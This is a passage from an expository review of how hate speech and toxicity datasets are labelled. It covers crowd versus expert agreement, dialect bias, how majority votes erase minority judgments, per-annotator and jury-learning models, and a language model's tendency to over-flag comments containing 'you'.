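Experts also differ among themselves. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025), which covers English hate speech datasets, found that "expert" can mean the researchers themselves or the staff of campaigning organisations. CrowdWorkSheets describes a study in which annotators with ties to Chicago communities diverged significantly from trained graduate students of social work. In Waseem's sample of 6,909 tweets, 2,876 already had labels from two researchers, who had devised the checklist that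 the activists later used. Kappa between the old and new labels averaged only 0.14 across the groups of annotators, and nearly all the disagreements were over tweets that the researchers had called hateful and the new annotators had not. The researchers had found hate in just 96 of the 2,876 tweets, which makes a low kappa likely, but sharing a checklist plainly did not make the annotators apply the same standard.

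Agreement with experts also varies with politics. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, 2023) used 140 tweets relating to seven public figures. Two of the researchers and a specialist in discrimination and speech law had judged 50 of the tweets to be misogynistic hate speech. In a first round, 109 Mechanical Turk workers each labelled 15 tweets as hate speech or not.

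Left-leaning workers agreed with the expert labels on 70.3% of tweets, compared with 62.6% for right-leaning workers and 57.5% for those in the centre. Left-leaning workers also tagged fewer tweets as hate speech than right-leaning workers did (28.9% against 41.5%). Workers with high scores for benevolent sexism, which includes the belief that women need protecting, agreed less with the experts (a correlation of −0.47 over both rounds) and tagged more tweets as hate speech (0.48). Hostile sexism correlated much more weakly with agreement (−0.17).

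Left-leaning workers' closer agreement with the experts does not necessarily mean they are better at recognising misogyny. The experts judged 90 of the 140 tweets not hateful, so a worker who tagged nothing would have agreed with them on about 64%, which was also the average for the 109 workers. On such a set, reluctance to use the label raises agreement even if the worker has no particular insight.

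The second round supports the same conclusion. Workers now chose between five defined kinds of hate speech and "not hate speech", with examples. They labelled 75% of the hateful tweets as hate speech, up from 50%, but also 50% of the other tweets, up from 28%. The more detailed instructions made workers more likely to label tweets as hate speech, but not much better at distinguishing hateful tweets from the rest.

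Hettiachchi and colleagues acknowledge that the expert labels are not ground truth. They suggest that developers could use such findings to choose workers who will agree with experts, but warn that selecting people by demographics could add bias. Methods that weight workers by their record on expert-labelled items have a similar effect, though an unintended one, and on this task would give left-leaning workers more influence.

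A crowd label may not record what the worker thinks. Hettiachchi and colleagues interviewed nine other workers, and most said they put the task instructions ahead of their own views because a requester who dislikes the answers can refuse to pay. Several said they looked for particular words that stood out, which would help explain why crowds flag so much.

### When workers and experts answer the same questions

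Two recent studies found much closer agreement between crowds and experts than Waseem did. In Hakimi and colleagues' 2026 study, a domain expert relabelled 120 comments without seeing the workers' answers and matched their majority label on 88.3% of them (kappa 0.73). The expert agreed with individual workers (average kappa 0.65) more than the workers agreed with each other (0.47). This pattern, the opposite of Waseem's, is what one would expect if the expert and the workers shared a standard that individual workers applied unevenly.

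The questions may account for much of the difference. In an early trial, Hakimi and colleagues asked ten workers whether a comment was anti-immigrant, and kappa was 0.175. They then asked two questions instead, first whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy, and second whether it portrays these groups negatively. A new set of workers, excluding two who did poorly in a qualifying test, reached about 0.49 in the pilot. The expert answered the same two questions. A comment that calls for limits on immigration without insulting immigrants gets a "no" on the second, so workers no longer have to decide for themselves whether such a comment is anti-immigrant. This builds one definition into the task, and a single expert's check on 120 comments can't show that the definition is the right one.

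In *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse*, Barbarestani, Maks and Vossen (2025) served as the experts. In 39 Reddit conversations, they and five crowd workers marked comments that inappropriately target a person or group. Kappa averaged 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.36 between pairs of workers. It was also 0.58 between the experts' merged labels and the workers' majority labels, so the crowd as a whole agreed with the experts about as well as one expert agreed with another. Merging evened out individual differences in both sets of labels, which tends to raise agreement, but Waseem's crowd labels were also merged and still reached only 0.34.

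### Dividing the work between crowds and experts

Waseem suggested that experts concentrate on the items that crowd workers disagree about. In Hakimi and colleagues' data, the expert disagreed with the workers' majority on 14 of the 120 comments, and 11 of those were among the 39 on which the workers had split. Sending only the split comments to the expert would have resolved 11 of the 14 disagreements in about a third of the expert's time.

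*Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) is a dataset of implicit hate speech, which expresses hate through hints, irony or coded terms. Three Mechanical Turk workers first labelled each tweet as explicit hate, implicit hate or neither. They were unanimous on only 45.6% of tweets but reached a majority on 95.3%. The majority labelled 4,909 tweets as implicit hate.

ElSherief and colleagues then sorted these tweets into six kinds, such as white grievance, incitement and threats. Crowd workers agreed less than 30% of the time in trials, so the team trained three research assistants instead. The assistants labelled seven small batches, discussing their disagreements after each one, until their kappa on 150 new tweets was 0.61. Each then labelled a separate share of the tweets alone, and a check halfway through gave a kappa of 0.55. These "experts" were trained to apply one set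 of definitions and did not have the activists' experience or commitments.

The assistants rejected about 15% of the 4,909 tweets the crowd had flagged, leaving 4,153 that they judged hateful. Checking only flagged tweets makes sense when crowds tend to flag too much. But untrained readers are likely to miss implicit hate, and the assistants could not catch what the crowd had missed because they did not review the 13,291 tweets it had not flagged.

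Waseem's scheme would catch those misses where at least one worker noticed the hint, but not those where the workers were unanimous. To find the rest, an expert has to label a sample of unanimous items as well. Hakimi and colleagues' expert labelled 81 such comments and disagreed with the unanimous label on three.

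## Large toxicity datasets and errors that more labels do not remove

Waseem's dataset has 6,909 tweets, while the datasets that researchers usually train toxicity classifiers on have between about 25,000 and nearly two million items. Crowd workers labelled all four datasets described here. The datasets' builders had to decide which texts to sample, what to ask about them, how many people to ask and how to turn the answers into a label. Each decision can introduce errors that will recur in any extra labels.

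### How the datasets were built

Abuse is rare, so a random sample contains little of it. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) found that only 0.9% of 37,611 random comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages were personal attacks. To collect more attacks, they added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for attacking others, taking five comments around each block. Of these added comments, 16.9% were attacks.

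CrowdFlower workers answered the question "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" Wulczyn and colleagues had tried several wordings on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. This is a sensible way to reduce random error, but a wording can also increase agreement by leading everyone to rely on the same superficial cue. Even with the chosen wording, agreement was only 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that can handle many annotators.

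*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced Jigsaw's later and much larger dataset, Civil Comments, which contains nearly two million comments from news sites. Crowd workers rated each comment "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic", where toxic means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports that the workers saw each comment without the one it replied to, and that kappa between a single worker and the majority of the others was 0.43. The published label is the share of workers who called the comment toxic, and researchers usually count it as toxic if the share is at least half.

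For *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) started from Hatebase, an online list of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hate speech. They found 33,458 Twitter users who had used these terms, collected 85.4 million of their tweets, and drew 25,000 at random from those containing a listed term. They had workers label each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. They gave the workers a definition, asked them to consider context, and warned them that an offensive word does not by itself make a tweet hate speech.

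CrowdFlower gave these labels an agreement score of 92%, which makes the workers sound more consistent than they were. All the workers agreed on only about 66% of tweets, so two workers picked at random would agree on roughly 77%. They agreed least on hate speech, where they were unanimous on only about a quarter of the tweets that a majority gave that label, compared with about 70% in the other two classes.

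Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, relied less on keywords. They started with 32 million tweets posted over eleven days, removed spam and retweets, and planned a sample of 80,000. Seven eighths of the sample was random, and the rest had a strongly negative tone and at least one offensive word. They first tried seven labels on 300 tweets, then merged or dropped the labels that workers confused, which left "hateful", "abusive", "spam" and "normal".

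The table counts 99,996 tweets for this dataset because the released version is larger than the planned one. The Civil Comments figures come from *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (Arhin, Baldini and colleagues, 2021), and the number of workers per tweet in the Davidson data comes from *HateCheck* (2020).

| Dataset | Items | Workers per item | Final label | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia attacks | 115,737 | at least 10 | majority or share of votes | 11.7% |
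| Civil Comments | 1,804,874 | usually 4, ranging from 3 to 4,936 | share of votes | 7% at a threshold of one half |
| Davidson tweets | 24,802 | usually 3, up to 9 | majority | 6% hate speech, 77% offensive |
| Founta tweets | 99,996 | 5 | one of four labels | 5% hateful, 27% abusive |

The last row is surprising because Founta and colleagues put the natural rate of abusive tweets at between 0.1% and 3%, depending on the type, but 32% of the released tweets are labelled abusive or hateful. Unless nearly all of the extra 20,000 tweets were chosen because they were likely to be abusive, workers must have applied these labels to many ordinary tweets.

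### What ten workers per comment can fix

Wulczyn and colleagues measured how much each extra worker helps. They had 8,000 comments labelled 20 times each, and used the votes of one group of workers to predict the majority view of ten others. They scored these predictions by the chance that a comment the ten call an attack ranks above one they do not.

- One worker scored 0.885.
- Three workers scored 0.955.
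- Five workers scored 0.971.
- Ten workers scored 0.985.

Most of the gain comes from the first few workers, as one would expect if the extra votes were removing random error. Wulczyn and colleagues also trained classifiers on the share of workers who judged a comment to be an attack, instead of on the majority label. This improved predictions of both the majority view and the share, which agrees with Cheng and colleagues' theory that merging votes discards useful information.

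But the test compares workers with other workers from the same pool. If all of them misread a certain kind of comment, ten workers' labels will still predict another ten's very well. Wulczyn and colleagues acknowledge that they knew little about their 4,053 workers, whose idea of a personal attack might differ from that of the Wikipedia community.

Civil Comments shows how large an effect shared by raters can be. The original workers labelled replies without seeing the preceding comment, and other researchers later had different raters relabel some of those replies with it visible. Of the 9,903 replies that Yue and Vance use, the original workers called 7.2% toxic and the later raters called 1.2% toxic. Context may not explain the whole gap, because the raters also differed. If it explains much of the gap, hiring more workers to read the replies in isolation would have made the estimated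 toxicity rate more precise, but it would still have been wrong, at least for a moderator who can see the conversation.

### African American English and toxic labels

The best-documented shared error concerns African American English, a dialect used by many African Americans and some other people. Some of its ordinary expressions contain words that sound rude to outsiders. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, give the example of "I saw his ass yesterday", which speakers of the dialect understand as harmless. Perspective, Jigsaw's public toxicity-scoring service, gave it a score of 95%, compared with 6% for "I saw him yesterday."

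Sap and colleagues used a program that estimates from a tweet's words how likely it is to be in African American English. This probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the Davidson data and 0.35 with "abusive" in the Founta data. Its correlations with the hate labels were weaker, at −0.06 in the Davidson data and 0.14 in the Founta data. Davidson and colleagues had warned workers not to treat an offensive word as proof of hate speech, so workers may have labelled some dialect tweets "offensive" instead of hate speech, rather than labelling them "neither".

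Classifiers trained on these labels repeated the pattern. The next table shows, for each class, how often they wrongly flagged tweets that the crowd had not put in that class.

| Training data | Wrong label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson tweets | offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Founta tweets | abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The Founta data have four times as many tweets, five workers per tweet instead of three, and mostly random sampling. Their error rates are lower, but in both rows the dialect is flagged five to six times as often as white-aligned English. The comparison does not isolate the effect of scale, because the two datasets also differ in their definitions, but it gives no sign that the bias shrinks as the data grow.

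Overall accuracy did not reveal the problem. The classifier trained on the Davidson data was more accurate on dialect tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned ones (87.5%), probably because workers had labelled most of the dialect tweets offensive and the classifier followed them. The false-positive rates may also be too low, because they are calculated only from tweets that the crowd had not put in the class. If the crowd and the classifier both called a harmless tweet offensive, it counts as a correct answer.

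Sap and colleagues then ran both classifiers on other collections of tweets. The one trained on the Davidson data gave dialect tweets an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, against 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. Among users who had stated their race, the averages were 20.0% for tweets by African American users and 13.5% for tweets by white users. These collections have no toxicity labels, so the comparison assumes that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in the other.

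### Telling workers about the dialect

A correlation between dialect and labels could also arise if the dialect tweets in these samples really were more offensive. To test whether the workers' judgments contributed to it, Sap and colleagues ran an experiment on Mechanical Turk with 1,351 tweets from the two datasets. A control group saw only the tweet. A second group also saw the tweet's estimated dialect and was told to treat it as a clue to the author's race. A third group was asked to consider the author's likely race. The groups had no workers in common, and each tweet was labelled by five workers from each group.

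| Dialect tweets judged offensive | Control | Told the dialect | Asked to consider race |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes", could offend anyone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| "Yes", offensive to the worker | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of extra information significantly lowered ratings of whether a tweet could offend anyone, but only the prompt about race significantly lowered ratings of whether the tweet offended the worker. The tweets were the same in every group, so what workers knew about the author must have changed their labels.

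The experiment does not prove that the lower figures are correct. Three quarters of the workers described themselves as white, and Sap and colleagues note that workers could have adjusted their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. But if speakers of the dialect would find the tweets harmless, as they find the example phrases, the control group's extra flags are systematic errors.

If most workers who see only the text call a harmless tweet offensive, extra votes make the wrong label more certain, as with the sarcastic comment that most annotators misread. A small panel whose members don't know the dialect can make the same mistake, even if they are careful and discuss the tweet. The experiment supports giving annotators more information, which a developer can do for a panel or for a crowd.

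### Who the raters are and what they believe

Some of the variation in toxicity labels comes from raters' beliefs. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts and then measured their attitudes. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swear words.

The results were strongest for the anti-Black posts. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated these posts as less offensive (a correlation of −0.51) and less racist (−0.57). The scale therefore accounts for about a third of the variation between raters in the racism ratings. More conservative raters also rated the posts as less offensive (−0.37) and less racist (−0.44). The rater's race mattered less. Black raters gave an average offensiveness score of 3.85 out of 5 and white raters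 3.59, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations.

Raters' beliefs had much weaker links with their ratings of the dialect posts. Racist beliefs correlated at only 0.09 with rating these posts as racist, and Black and white raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found them. Hiring Black annotators may therefore not be enough to remove dialect bias. But the five dialect posts contained no vulgar words, which outsiders often misread. In a second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, some of the dialect posts did contain such words, and conservative raters found the dialect posts somewhat more offensive and more racist.

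The 2022 study *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* looked at identity on a larger scale, using three pools of American raters: people who identified as African American, as LGBTQ, or as neither. Five raters from each pool labelled each of 25,500 news comments. On average, the pools gave very similar labels. The odds that a rater in the third pool would call a comment toxic were 0.96 times those for the LGBTQ pool, and did not differ significantly from those for the African American pool. The largest gap was over threats, where the third pool's odds were 0.71 times those for the African American pool.

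These averages hide disagreements that partly cancel out. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* reports that the third pool's average toxicity rating differed from each of the other pools' by at least one point, on a four-point scale, for about 12% of comments. The differences went in both directions. Some must be due to chance, because two groups of five raters from the same pool would also differ by a point on some comments. About 71% of the comments with large differences mentioned one of the two identities, compared with about half of those with no difference. This fits the idea that group members read such comments differently, although comments about identity may divide any group of raters more.

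Adding raters from the same source does not change the mix of beliefs behind the labels. If a platform's workers are mostly white and liberal, as they were in the 641-person study, a larger sample estimates those workers' views more precisely. A developer who wants a different mix has to recruit differently, or weight the votes and justify the weights.

### What a few hundred items cannot cover

A small dataset is still not better by default, because it may contain too few examples of what the classifier has to learn. A panel that labelled 500 random Wikipedia comments would find only four or five personal attacks. The full Wikipedia dataset contains about 13,500 attacks, and Civil Comments has 120,084 comments above the usual toxicity threshold.

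Large datasets also make it possible to find biases. Borkan and colleagues tested whether classifiers treat words such as "gay" and "Muslim" as signs of toxicity. One test pairs harmless comments that mention a group with toxic comments that don't, and measures how often the classifier rates the harmless one as more toxic. To do this for many groups, they needed the 450,000 comments in Civil Comments that are labelled with the identities they mention. In a set of 500 comments, a group mentioned in 1% of them would appear in only five, most of them probably harmless.

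A large pool of raters helps for a similar reason. In the 641-person study, 13% of raters were Black, so about half of all random five-person panels from that pool would have no Black member. Civil Comments had 8,899 raters. A developer can choose a panel deliberately, but five people are too few to show how opinion varies within each group.

Even a large dataset can miss rare abuse if the sampling method excludes it. The Davidson data contain 1,430 tweets labelled as hate speech, and every one includes a term from the Hatebase list. The classifier that Davidson and colleagues trained on the data missed almost 40% of the hate speech. It did best on common kinds, such as anti-Black racism and homophobia with obvious slurs, and mislabelled a tweet calling for Chinese people to be deported. A small dataset can include such cases on purpose, but only if the people building it know to look for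 them.

### Language models as toxicity labellers

Researchers can now use a language model to label millions of comments inexpensively, but the model's mistakes may have something in common. Much research on online toxicity has relied on Perspective, which closes at the end of 2026, so researchers will soon have to replace it. Yue and Vance compared seven language models with the crowd's labels on Civil Comments. They had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 answer the raters' question for 1.25 million comments. The crowd's majority labelled 7.6% of these toxic, while Haiku labelled 22% toxic.

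Much of the excess came from the word "you". Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those with no form of "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single crowd worker flagged 6% and 10% of these two groups, respectively.

Yue and Vance confirmed the cause by editing comments. Changing "you" to "they" in clearly harmless replies deep in a conversation lowered Haiku's flag rate from 28.4% to 19.5%. Changing "they" to "you" in other harmless replies raised it from 9.8% to 14.6%. All seven models flagged comments containing "you" too often, but the effect on conclusions was smaller for the open models and undetectable for one of them.

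The error matters because "you" is more common deeper in a conversation. It appears in 23% of harmless opening comments but in 61% of harmless replies six or more levels down. A researcher who relied on Haiku would conclude that toxicity rises by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, whereas the crowd's labels show a fall of 0.12 points.

The arithmetic is a more general version of the 1 − 2e rule for random errors. For a trend of this kind, Yue and Vance prove that

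measured trend = (TPR − FPR) × human trend + S,

where TPR is the share of toxic comments the model flags, FPR is the share of non-toxic comments it flags, and S is the part of the trend that comes from errors becoming more or less common deeper in the conversation. If errors are unrelated to depth, S is zero on average and the trend only shrinks. Haiku flags about 65% of toxic comments and 19% of the others, so random errors would have shrunk the crowd's −0.12 to about −0.06. The remaining 0.99 points of Haiku's +0.93 must come from S. The textbook correction divides the measured trend by TPR − FPR, here about 0.46, to undo the shrinkage. This also inflates S, and the "corrected" trend becomes +2.02, further from the crowd's figure than before.

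Better prompts did not reduce the distortion. When Yue and Vance told Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic, the distortion grew by a fifth. It also grew when they showed Haiku the comment being replied to, and when Haiku reasoned at length before answering. Eight labelled examples raised Haiku's kappa with the crowd from 0.25 to 0.27 but also increased the distortion. Kappa does not reliably detect this distortion because it pools comments from every depth. A model with a kappa of 0.9 that flagged as many comments as the crowd could still produce any trend from −1.30 to +1.65 points per level.

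### How many human labels are needed

Yue and Vance propose using human labels to estimate the trend directly. Their method has people label the comments that affect the trend most and are hardest to predict. It predicts the rest, then uses the human labels to correct the predictions. In simulations on Civil Comments, the typical margin of error for the depth trend was

- 1.34 points per level with 250 human-labelled comments,
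- 0.54 points with 1,000,
- 0.16 points with 8,000.

About 1,000 human labels are therefore enough to rule out Haiku's rising trend, but 250 are not. Even 8,000 are too few to distinguish the crowd's slight fall from no trend. Questions about pairs of comments need more labels. The method usually needed 8,000 to 16,000 to detect errors in how strongly a toxic comment predicts a toxic reply, and in several cases even 16,000 were too few. For another kind of analysis, *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) found that 10,000 randomly chosen human annotations were enough to correct statistically for Perspective's errors in a regression on 448,000 Civil Comments.

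In the simulations, each human label is the majority view of several workers. The margins were 1.53 times as wide with one worker per comment and 1.16 times as wide with three. Because margins shrink with the square root of the number of comments, matching the original precision would take about 2.3 times as many comments with one vote each, or 1.35 times as many with three. Collecting one vote per comment would therefore again require fewer votes in total, about 2.3 for every original comment compared with about four.

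All these figures concern matching a language model's results to the crowd's. If crowd workers mistake a dialect for rudeness, another thousand labels from the same workers will reinforce the mistake. The dialect experiment could reveal it with 1,351 tweets because some of its workers had information that the original labellers lacked.

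## HateXplain and the judgments a majority vote removes

HateXplain (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) is a hate speech dataset that keeps each annotator's label as well as the merged one, so researchers can see which judgments the majority vote removed. The team used lists of hateful and offensive words to gather 20,148 posts from Twitter and from Gab, a social network with little moderation. Three Mechanical Turk workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and named any groups it targeted. If most of them called a post hateful or offensive, workers also highlighted the words that justified the label. They highlighted between five and six words per post on average, and the average post had 23.

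The workers agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46. They gave three different labels to 919 posts, which Mathew and colleagues left out of their analysis. Opinion may be more divided than the labels suggest, because the team first tested 621 workers on 20 posts each and kept the 253 who classified them accurately. Someone with an unusual but sincere idea of hate speech could have failed that test.

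### How extra votes erase a minority judgment

The *Dataset Card for hatexplain* on Hugging Face includes a sample post that two workers labelled hate speech and one labelled offensive. The majority label is "hate speech", so a classifier that uses majority labels is trained without the third worker's judgment.

A majority vote is less likely to record a minority's judgment when more people vote. Suppose everyone reads a comment correctly and 30% find it hateful. A developer who asks one person at random will get the answer "hateful" 30% of the time, but a majority of five will give that answer only 16% of the time, because at least three of the five must belong to the 30%.

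| People asked | Chance that the label is "not hateful" | "Hateful" labels per 1,000 such comments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 300 |
| 3 | 78% | 216 |
| 5 | 84% | 163 |
| 9 | 90% | 99 |
| 25 | 98% | 17 |

The same arithmetic makes voting useful against random error, where five votes cut a 30% error rate to 16%. But a majority vote does not distinguish a dissenting reader from a careless one. Training data with single labels would mark 300 of every 1,000 such comments as "hateful", whereas 25 votes per comment would leave only 17, and those would look like mistakes.

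A minority concentrated in one group fares even worse. If a tenth of annotators belong to the group a comment attacks, and only they recognise it as an attack, a majority vote of five will label it hateful less than 1% of the time. About 59% of such votes would include nobody from the group.

### Where HateXplain's annotators disagree

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, a reanalysis of HateXplain from June 2026, found that annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts and on 950 test posts. On 405 of those test posts (42.6%), they differed only over whether the post was hateful or merely offensive. The reanalysis takes this as a sign that people draw the line between offence and hatred in different places.

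The 42.6% figure is weaker evidence for that than it looks. On 672 of the disputed posts, two annotators chose the same harmful label and one dissented. If the dissenters had picked one of the other two labels at random, half would have picked the other harmful label, and 60% actually did. The significance test reported beside the figure instead tests whether disagreement is more common on posts labelled offensive (67.9%) than on those labelled hateful (50.5%) or normal (35.5%). It clearly is, but "offensive" is the middle label, between "normal" and "hateful", so careless annotators would also disagree most often on those posts.

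The other 545 disputed posts matter at least as much, because at least one annotator labelled each of them normal. On 278 of them, two annotators chose normal and one chose offensive or hateful. On the remaining 267, only one chose normal. If a platform removes hate speech but allows offensive posts, what stays up depends on how it resolves the 405 splits between those two labels. If it removes both, only the 545 disagreements affect the outcome.

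### What classifiers do with disputed posts

The reanalysis trained three classifiers based on BERT, an older language model that researchers often adapt for such tasks. The first learned from the majority labels, and the second from each label's share of the votes, so that a two-to-one split became 67% and 33%. The third had a separate output for each of the 106 annotators with at least 50 training posts, and averaged those outputs to classify each post.

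| | Majority labels | Vote shares | Separate annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Disputed posts: gave the majority's label | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Disputed posts: gave the minority's label | 29.1% | 30.8% | 30.7% |
| Disputed posts: gave a label nobody chose | 13.0% | 11.5% | 14.8% |
| Average confidence when wrong on hate/offensive splits | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

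On disputed posts, the three classifiers gave the majority's label 55% to 58% of the time. The reanalysis puts each classifier's agreement with the majority at about 70%, but it counts every label that didn't match the minority's, including labels that no annotator had chosen.

When the classifiers gave a label that some annotator had chosen, they gave the majority's label about twice as often as the minority's. An annotator drawn at random from a two-to-one split would also have chosen the majority label two times in three. The classifiers therefore do not seem to lean towards the majority any more than the annotators' votes do, but they are poor at predicting which label will win the majority on a disputed post.

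A more serious problem is that the classifier trained on majority labels was 71% confident, on average, when it misclassified a post that annotators had split between hateful and offensive. Its training labels did not record that disagreement. The classifier with separate outputs was less confident but also less accurate. On disputed posts that the majority called offensive, it gave the majority's label 24.5% of the time, compared with 45.4% for the classifier trained on majority labels.

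The reanalysis concludes that changes to training can't repair the labels, and that developers should instead change how they collect them, for instance by replacing the three labels with a scale of harm. But its accuracy figures count every match with a minority annotator as a failure, so a classifier that reproduced minority judgments would score worse than one that ignored them.

### Highlighted words as a test for careless reading

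If the dissenters had misread the posts, they would probably have highlighted different words from the other annotators. The reanalysis checked this on posts where annotators split between "hateful" and "offensive". For each pair of annotators, it divided the number of words both highlighted by the number at least one highlighted, so 1 means identical highlights and 0 means no overlap.

Pairs of annotators who chose different labels averaged 0.586, and pairs who chose the same label averaged 0.568, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.770). Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words but gave different labels. According to the reanalysis, these annotators weighed the same evidence and came to different conclusions.

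The way Mathew and colleagues collected the highlights undermines this test. They waited until the majority label was known, then asked workers to highlight the words that justified it. A worker who had voted "offensive" on a post the others called hateful was therefore marking the words that made it hateful. They also tried to have the original annotators do the highlighting but couldn't always do so, so some highlights may come from people who had never disagreed with anyone. The two averages could therefore easily come out the same whatever had caused the disagreement.

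The posts also make it likely that annotators' highlights will overlap. The three most frequent content words in the highlights for hate speech appear in 30% of hateful posts, and the three most frequent for offensive speech appear in 47% of offensive posts. Annotators would probably mark the slur whether they skimmed the post, thought hard about it, or misunderstood the instructions on how hate speech differs from offensive speech. The reanalysis concedes that one annotator in a two-to-one split may have misread the post.

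### Keeping the disagreement in the dataset

Perspectivism is the view that datasets should preserve disagreement. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) distinguishes a weak and a strong form. Weak perspectivists collect many judgments on each item but may merge them into one label, while strong perspectivists keep every label through training and testing.

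Cabitza and colleagues extend the argument beyond matters of taste to medical diagnosis. They describe a study in which 13 expert radiologists diagnosed 427 medical images. None of them agreed with the majority on more than 89% of the images, so the majority labels, taken together, didn't match any one expert's diagnoses.

Cabitza and colleagues recommend at least 12 raters for a yes-or-no question, enough for a majority to be statistically significant. Three raters tossing coins would all agree a quarter of the time, so a unanimous vote of three is weak evidence of what the wider population thinks. With 12, a split of ten to two or wider would be unlikely to arise by chance. They acknowledge that their approach requires more raters, that training methods mostly assume one label per item, and that there is no single right answer to test against.

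### Predicting each annotator

The third classifier in the reanalysis uses a method introduced in *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021). A single BERT model has a separate output for each annotator. The outputs share the layers that process the text, so those layers learn from every post, while each output learns one person's judgments from the posts that person labelled.

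They tested the model on 27,665 Gab posts, which 18 annotators had labelled as hate speech or not, with about three labels per post. A majority vote over the model's 18 predictions scored an F1 of 59.5 against the annotators' majority labels, compared with 57.3 for a classifier trained directly on those labels. The model took 22 minutes to train, and the classifier took 20. Training 18 separate models took 158 minutes and gave a lower F1 of 53.5, because some annotators had labelled too few posts to train a model on.

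Predicting each annotator's labels may help predict the majority label, because majority labels can be inconsistent. If different annotators label two posts that contain the same phrase, the phrase may count as hateful in one and acceptable in the other. One person's labels are probably more consistent.

The final vote removes the minority view again, but the method keeps the 18 separate predictions, and the spread among them helps identify posts that would divide people. Davani and colleagues measured the spread on a scale from 0, where all 18 agree, to 0.25, where they split evenly. It averaged 0.049 on posts where the model predicted the majority label correctly and 0.170 where it did not.

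The method needs an identifier for each annotator and many labels from each. The Gab annotators had labelled 4,807 posts each on average. On a dataset of emotions in Reddit posts, where six of the 82 annotators had fewer than 100 training labels, the method beat ordinary training on only two of six emotions. When Davani and colleagues kept just the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels, the method beat ordinary training on four, though by small margins. HateXplain's 253 workers provided only about 180 training labels each on average, which may be why separate outputs did so badly there. Most crowd datasets have the same problem, since many workers label only a few dozen items.

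### Choosing a jury

A developer who can predict every annotator's ratings still has to decide whose predictions count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) has developers make that decision openly by choosing the make-up of a simulated jury. A developer might ask for six women and six men, or four Black jurors on posts about race. The software draws annotators at random to match, predicts how each would rate the comment, and averages the ratings. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up and reports the median verdict. It can also search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision.

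The jury model predicts an annotator's rating from the text of the comment and what it has learned about that annotator and the groups they belong to, much as a recommender system predicts how someone will rate a film. Gordon and colleagues trained it on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. On comments held out of training, an ordinary classifier's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.90 points on average, and the jury model's were off by 0.61.

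Most of that gain came from information about the individual annotator. A version given only each annotator's demographic groups had an average error of 0.81. Even so, the ordinary classifier was less accurate for some groups than others, with an average error of 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.87 for white ones. The full model reduced these to 0.65 and 0.60.

Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries, and could analyse the choices of 16. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the dataset's pool of annotators. Using them changed 14% of the classifications. The choice of jury therefore matters in practice, though this result doesn't show that the changed decisions were better.

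A jury still votes, so a modest change in its make-up may not be enough for a minority judgment to prevail. Suppose 60% of a targeted group and 20% of everyone else find a comment hateful. If the group makes up a tenth of the annotators, 24% of votes will be for "hateful". Giving the group half the seats raises that to 40%, still a minority. On a jury of twelve, the group needs ten seats before one can expect a majority for "hateful". A developer who wants the comment removed can choose a jury that will vote to remove it, and the method gives no guidance on when that would be legitimate. Gordon and colleagues would reply that every classifier already has a jury, which in their dataset was 74% white, and that choosing one deliberately is better.

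Jury learning requires personal information about every annotator and enough annotators in each group to draw from. HateXplain has annotator identifiers but no demographic data, so developers can't use jury learning on the dataset as it stands. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) may avoid this obstacle because it groups annotators by how far their labels agree.

### Predicting the targeted group's view

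Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) argue in *When the Majority is Wrong* that the people a post may harm are usually best placed to judge whether it is harmful, since they bear the consequences and have the relevant experience. Their system therefore predicts which group a post targets and then how members of that group would rate it.

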